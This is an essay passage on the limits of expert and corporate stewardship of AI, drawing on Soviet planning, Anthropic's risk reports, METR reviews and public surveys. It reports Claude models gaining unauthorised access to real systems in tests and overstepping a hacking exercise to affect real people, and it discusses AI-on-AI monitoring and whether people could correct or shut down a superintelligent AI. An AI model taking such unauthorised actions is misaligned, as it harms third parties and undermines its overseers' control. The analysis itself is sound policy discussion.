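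Unlike Palchinsky, individual AI experts can leave. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow. But people who leave can no longer see the company's newest models or argue against releasing them, and the colleagues who remain are likely to be less worried.

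Resignations may also matter less in future. Veblen thought engineers could halt industry because the owners could not manage without them. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Claude already "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. As AI does more of this work, a company has less to fear from a strike by its researchers.

An AI company can be the expert who displeases a patron. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that an appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September. In August, a court in California had found that a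 parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights, just as Truman was entitled to reject Oppenheimer's advice. It can also buy from another company. A government that brands a supplier a security risk goes further, because it warns other companies not to set conditions. Anthropic could at least sue, which none of the Soviet engineers could have done, and it won one of the two cases.

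Outside evaluators depend on companies for access, and METR described in its Frontier Risk Report how this affected its work. It let the four participating companies withdraw without anyone finding out, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. Its terms have improved since its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which Anthropic could have vetoed but did not. None of the four companies had the right to approve the Frontier Risk Report. METR still has to ask companies for information, whereas scientists monitoring the ozone layer could sample the air without permission from chemical companies.

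### What AI staff expect and what the public expects

The Technocrats recruited people who already believed in their cause, and came to think that few others were fit to join. People who work at AI companies are also self-selected, because someone who thinks AI will soon stall has little reason to apply. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and the American public mostly the same questions in *The AI expectations gap*. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public took part.

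| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
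| Median economic growth in 2030 when Anthropic's model uses their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

At the growth rates in the last row, an economy would double in about 13 years at 5.4 per cent a year and in less than four and a half years at 17.1 per cent.

Self-selection probably explains part of the gap, and financial interest may too, since many staff own shares in the company. But staff also use AI more and have seen models the public has not. The two groups agree about what AI can do now, and in both, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. This suggests that the groups differ more in what they have seen AI do than in how they think an economy works. The survey cannot show which group is right about 2030.

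The greater danger is that staff will assume that people who knew as much as they do would want the same policies. Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans suggests otherwise. People who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried about it than other people and less inclined to slow it down, but 74 per cent of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it, compared with 71 per cent of all respondents. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

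Most people are also not persuaded that AI will benefit them. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that overall sentiment about AI scored 42 out of 100 in an October survey of more than 7,300 American adults. Respondents expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Unlike the Technocrats, Anthropic measured the gap between its own members' views and everyone else's and published the result, although nothing obliges it to act on the public's views.

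### How low is low?

Enthoven's analysts could not calculate how much destruction was enough to deter an attack, and AI companies have similar difficulty calculating risk. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its August report, Anthropic also updated its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

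Outsiders can check whether the evidence supports calling a risk "low". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. But no test can establish how large a chance of catastrophe people should accept in return for new medicines, or for higher profits at an AI company.

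Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, generally treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year as the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. *AISN #81* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of human extinction at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Spread evenly, that is over 1 per cent a year, more than a hundred times the British limit. The estimate includes future models from every company, and Hubinger considers current models low-risk. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the AI industry as a whole is imposing a far greater risk than a chemical plant in Britain would be allowed to impose.

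Anthropic might have good technical reasons for changing its thresholds, since a company can discover that its first attempt measured the wrong thing. Somebody also has to choose thresholds while governments have none. Because Anthropic publishes its thresholds, critics can challenge them and a legislature could replace them with stricter ones, whereas few people outside the Pentagon could do either with McNamara's numbers.

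### Powers that outlast the emergency

In 1919, Smyth wanted to keep the wartime central direction of industry in peacetime. China adopted its one-child policy in response to a supposed population emergency and kept it for 35 years, long after births had fallen. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and then expand. The people who exercise these powers usually know most about whether the emergency is over, and they may lose their jobs if it is.

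Several AI proposals would create open-ended powers. Examples include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty and the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence, which has more than 133,000 signatories according to Rost. A national AI project could also easily outlast the race that justified it.

The danger from AI has no end date. Suppose a ban lapsed unless governments renewed it every two years, and each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of success. The ban would have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals. Expiry dates make it harder for inspectors to keep their powers forever, but they also give opponents of the ban repeated chances to end it too early.

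The kind of power people are prolonging also matters. A ban on very large training runs mostly prohibits an activity, and its inspectors would have much less power than the directors of the only laboratory allowed to build superintelligence. Enforcing the ban could still require intrusive searches.

### Experts who work for the owners

Veblen wanted engineers to replace the owners of industry, and he imagined them doing it through a strike. But many leading AI experts work for the owners or are owners themselves. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that it matters whether people can control AI, and also who controls those people. He imagines AI companies launching the equivalent of a national strike by refusing a country access to critical software. Owners, rather than engineers, would lead this strike.

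These experts have an important advantage over Gosplan because they can inspect and change the systems they are responsible for, instead of relying on reports from distant factories. But they judge their own work and may lose money if they judge it harshly.

Anthropic once promised to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about a model's risks, whatever its competitors did. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that the third version of the company's safety policy abandoned this commitment. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards and a delayed model release. His defense has some merit, but a promise that a company can drop when it becomes expensive is weak protection.

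Anthropic has also made operational mistakes. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found the records of the fourth incident only while gathering material for an outside review by METR, so the review was useful even before it began.

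Government experts make such mistakes too. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on the incident and no longer allows such access by default.

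Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own disclosures and from the access it gave METR, so the evidence cannot show that Anthropic is a worse steward than companies that reveal less.

### Faster machines and slower laws

AI can process far more information than any earlier planner, which should make supervision easier, but it can still miss important records. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude read them. At one minute per record, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years. However, an earlier search, also by AI, had missed the set of records that contained the fourth incident.

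The same abilities would help a government watch its citizens. Pournaras and colleagues warn that accurate prediction makes it easier to control and manipulate people, and that planners who rely on data may neglect things that are hard to measure, such as friendship and trust. They also point out that the world is becoming more complicated as computers improve, so planners with better machines may still fall behind. More information therefore makes some of Gosplan's mistakes less likely but an overconfident or oppressive planner more dangerous.

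Speed is a stronger argument for using experts. Legislators can take years to pass a law, and by then the models it was written for may be obsolete. An agency with standing powers can act sooner, as a central bank does when it changes interest rates. But experts can be slow too. On 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing, METR published its view that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the warning threshold. If AI is improving twice as fast as it used to, those 16 weeks allowed as much progress as about seven months did before. Fast change also leaves less time to take power back from experts who misuse it.

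### When the expert is an AI

Soviet planners and Pentagon analysts were no more intelligent than the people who supervised them. Rost argues that this rough equality, which he calls cognitive comparability, underlies most theories of government. A legislature can leave interest rates to a central bank because it can watch the bank, judge its results and take the power back. If the bank were a superintelligent AI, it would understand the legislature much better than the legislature understood it.

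Rost sets six conditions for giving such a system authority:

- its authority is legitimate
- it answers for its actions
- people can correct it or shut it down
- citizens can contest its decisions
- it stays within its limits
- the arrangement holds up under stress.

He finds structural failures in four of the six conditions. Better institutions might solve two of these by limiting the AI's powers and making the arrangement more resilient. He thinks the other two need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the AI's reasons and would be permanently at its mercy, even if it treated them well. The conditions would also tend to fail together, since they all depend on people being able to see what the AI is doing.

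On the philosopher Joseph Raz's view, people can accept an authority whose reasoning they do not understand if following its advice helps them do what they already have reason to do. A patient, for example, can judge a surgeon by how many earlier patients recovered. People could judge an AI that designs vaccines by its results too. This would work much less well for an AI that sets taxes, because people disagree about what a good result would be, or for decisions whose results appear only after decades.

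A traditional argument against rule by experts, which the political theorist Robert Dahl called "guardianship", is that nobody knows enough to deserve such power. This argument might not hold against a superintelligent AI. The argument that people must be able to remove their rulers would then become much more important. AI has already begun to help supervise AI, and Anthropic's August risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it is not independent if the reviewer shares the faults of the model under review.

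Disagreement among today's AI experts is some protection against a single group claiming to speak for science. Veblen assumed that engineers thought alike, but Bengio, Amodei and METR's researchers criticise one another in public. Their disagreement also makes it harder to justify handing decisions about AI to experts, because somebody else would first have to decide which of them to trust. But a government can still pick the experts who tell it what it wants to hear, as Soviet leaders did when they backed Lysenko.

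### Was it politics all along?

A defender of expert stewardship could reply that politicians rather than experts caused the worst historical failures, and this is largely true. The Politburo took the grain, Stalin ordered the canal, and Westmoreland and Johnson chose attrition in Vietnam.

Some failures were mistakes of method. The Technocrats freely chose to price goods by energy alone, and Song's frightening projection used an outdated birth rate that was too high. Gosplan's shortages continued for decades after Stalin's death. AI tests becoming less useful over time is a problem of the same kind.

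People who design an institution have to plan for bad politics, even though better politics would have prevented many deaths. Engineers do not accept a reactor that is safe only if every operator is sensible. An AI agency that works well under a careful president could become dangerous under one who dismisses its scientists, and so could a company trust after a change of owners.

### Companies and voters make mistakes too

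The other reply is that experts only have to be better than the alternatives. Markets handle very large risks poorly. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $2 billion, so the company should wait. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, and releasing the model is profitable. In Anthropic's survey, 47 per cent of Americans put legal liability for AI companies among their top three measures. Liability would help with smaller harms, but it cannot fully deter a company from risking more damage than it could pay for.

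Markets can also concentrate power. Carvalho thinks a few companies could come to control much of the world's mental work, because AI has so many uses and a company can sell it anywhere. He considers this outcome extreme rather than likely, and sees competition policy as an important defence against it. But strong competition can also discourage testing, since a company that stops to test its model may lose customers to one that does not.

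Elections are slow, and foreigners and future generations, who may suffer most from a mistake, cannot vote in them. Voters also have little time to study AI. In Anthropic's survey, 43 per cent of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government. But only 29 per cent put "independent watchdogs with real power" among their top three measures, so it is doubtful that most people who trust the experts also want them in charge.
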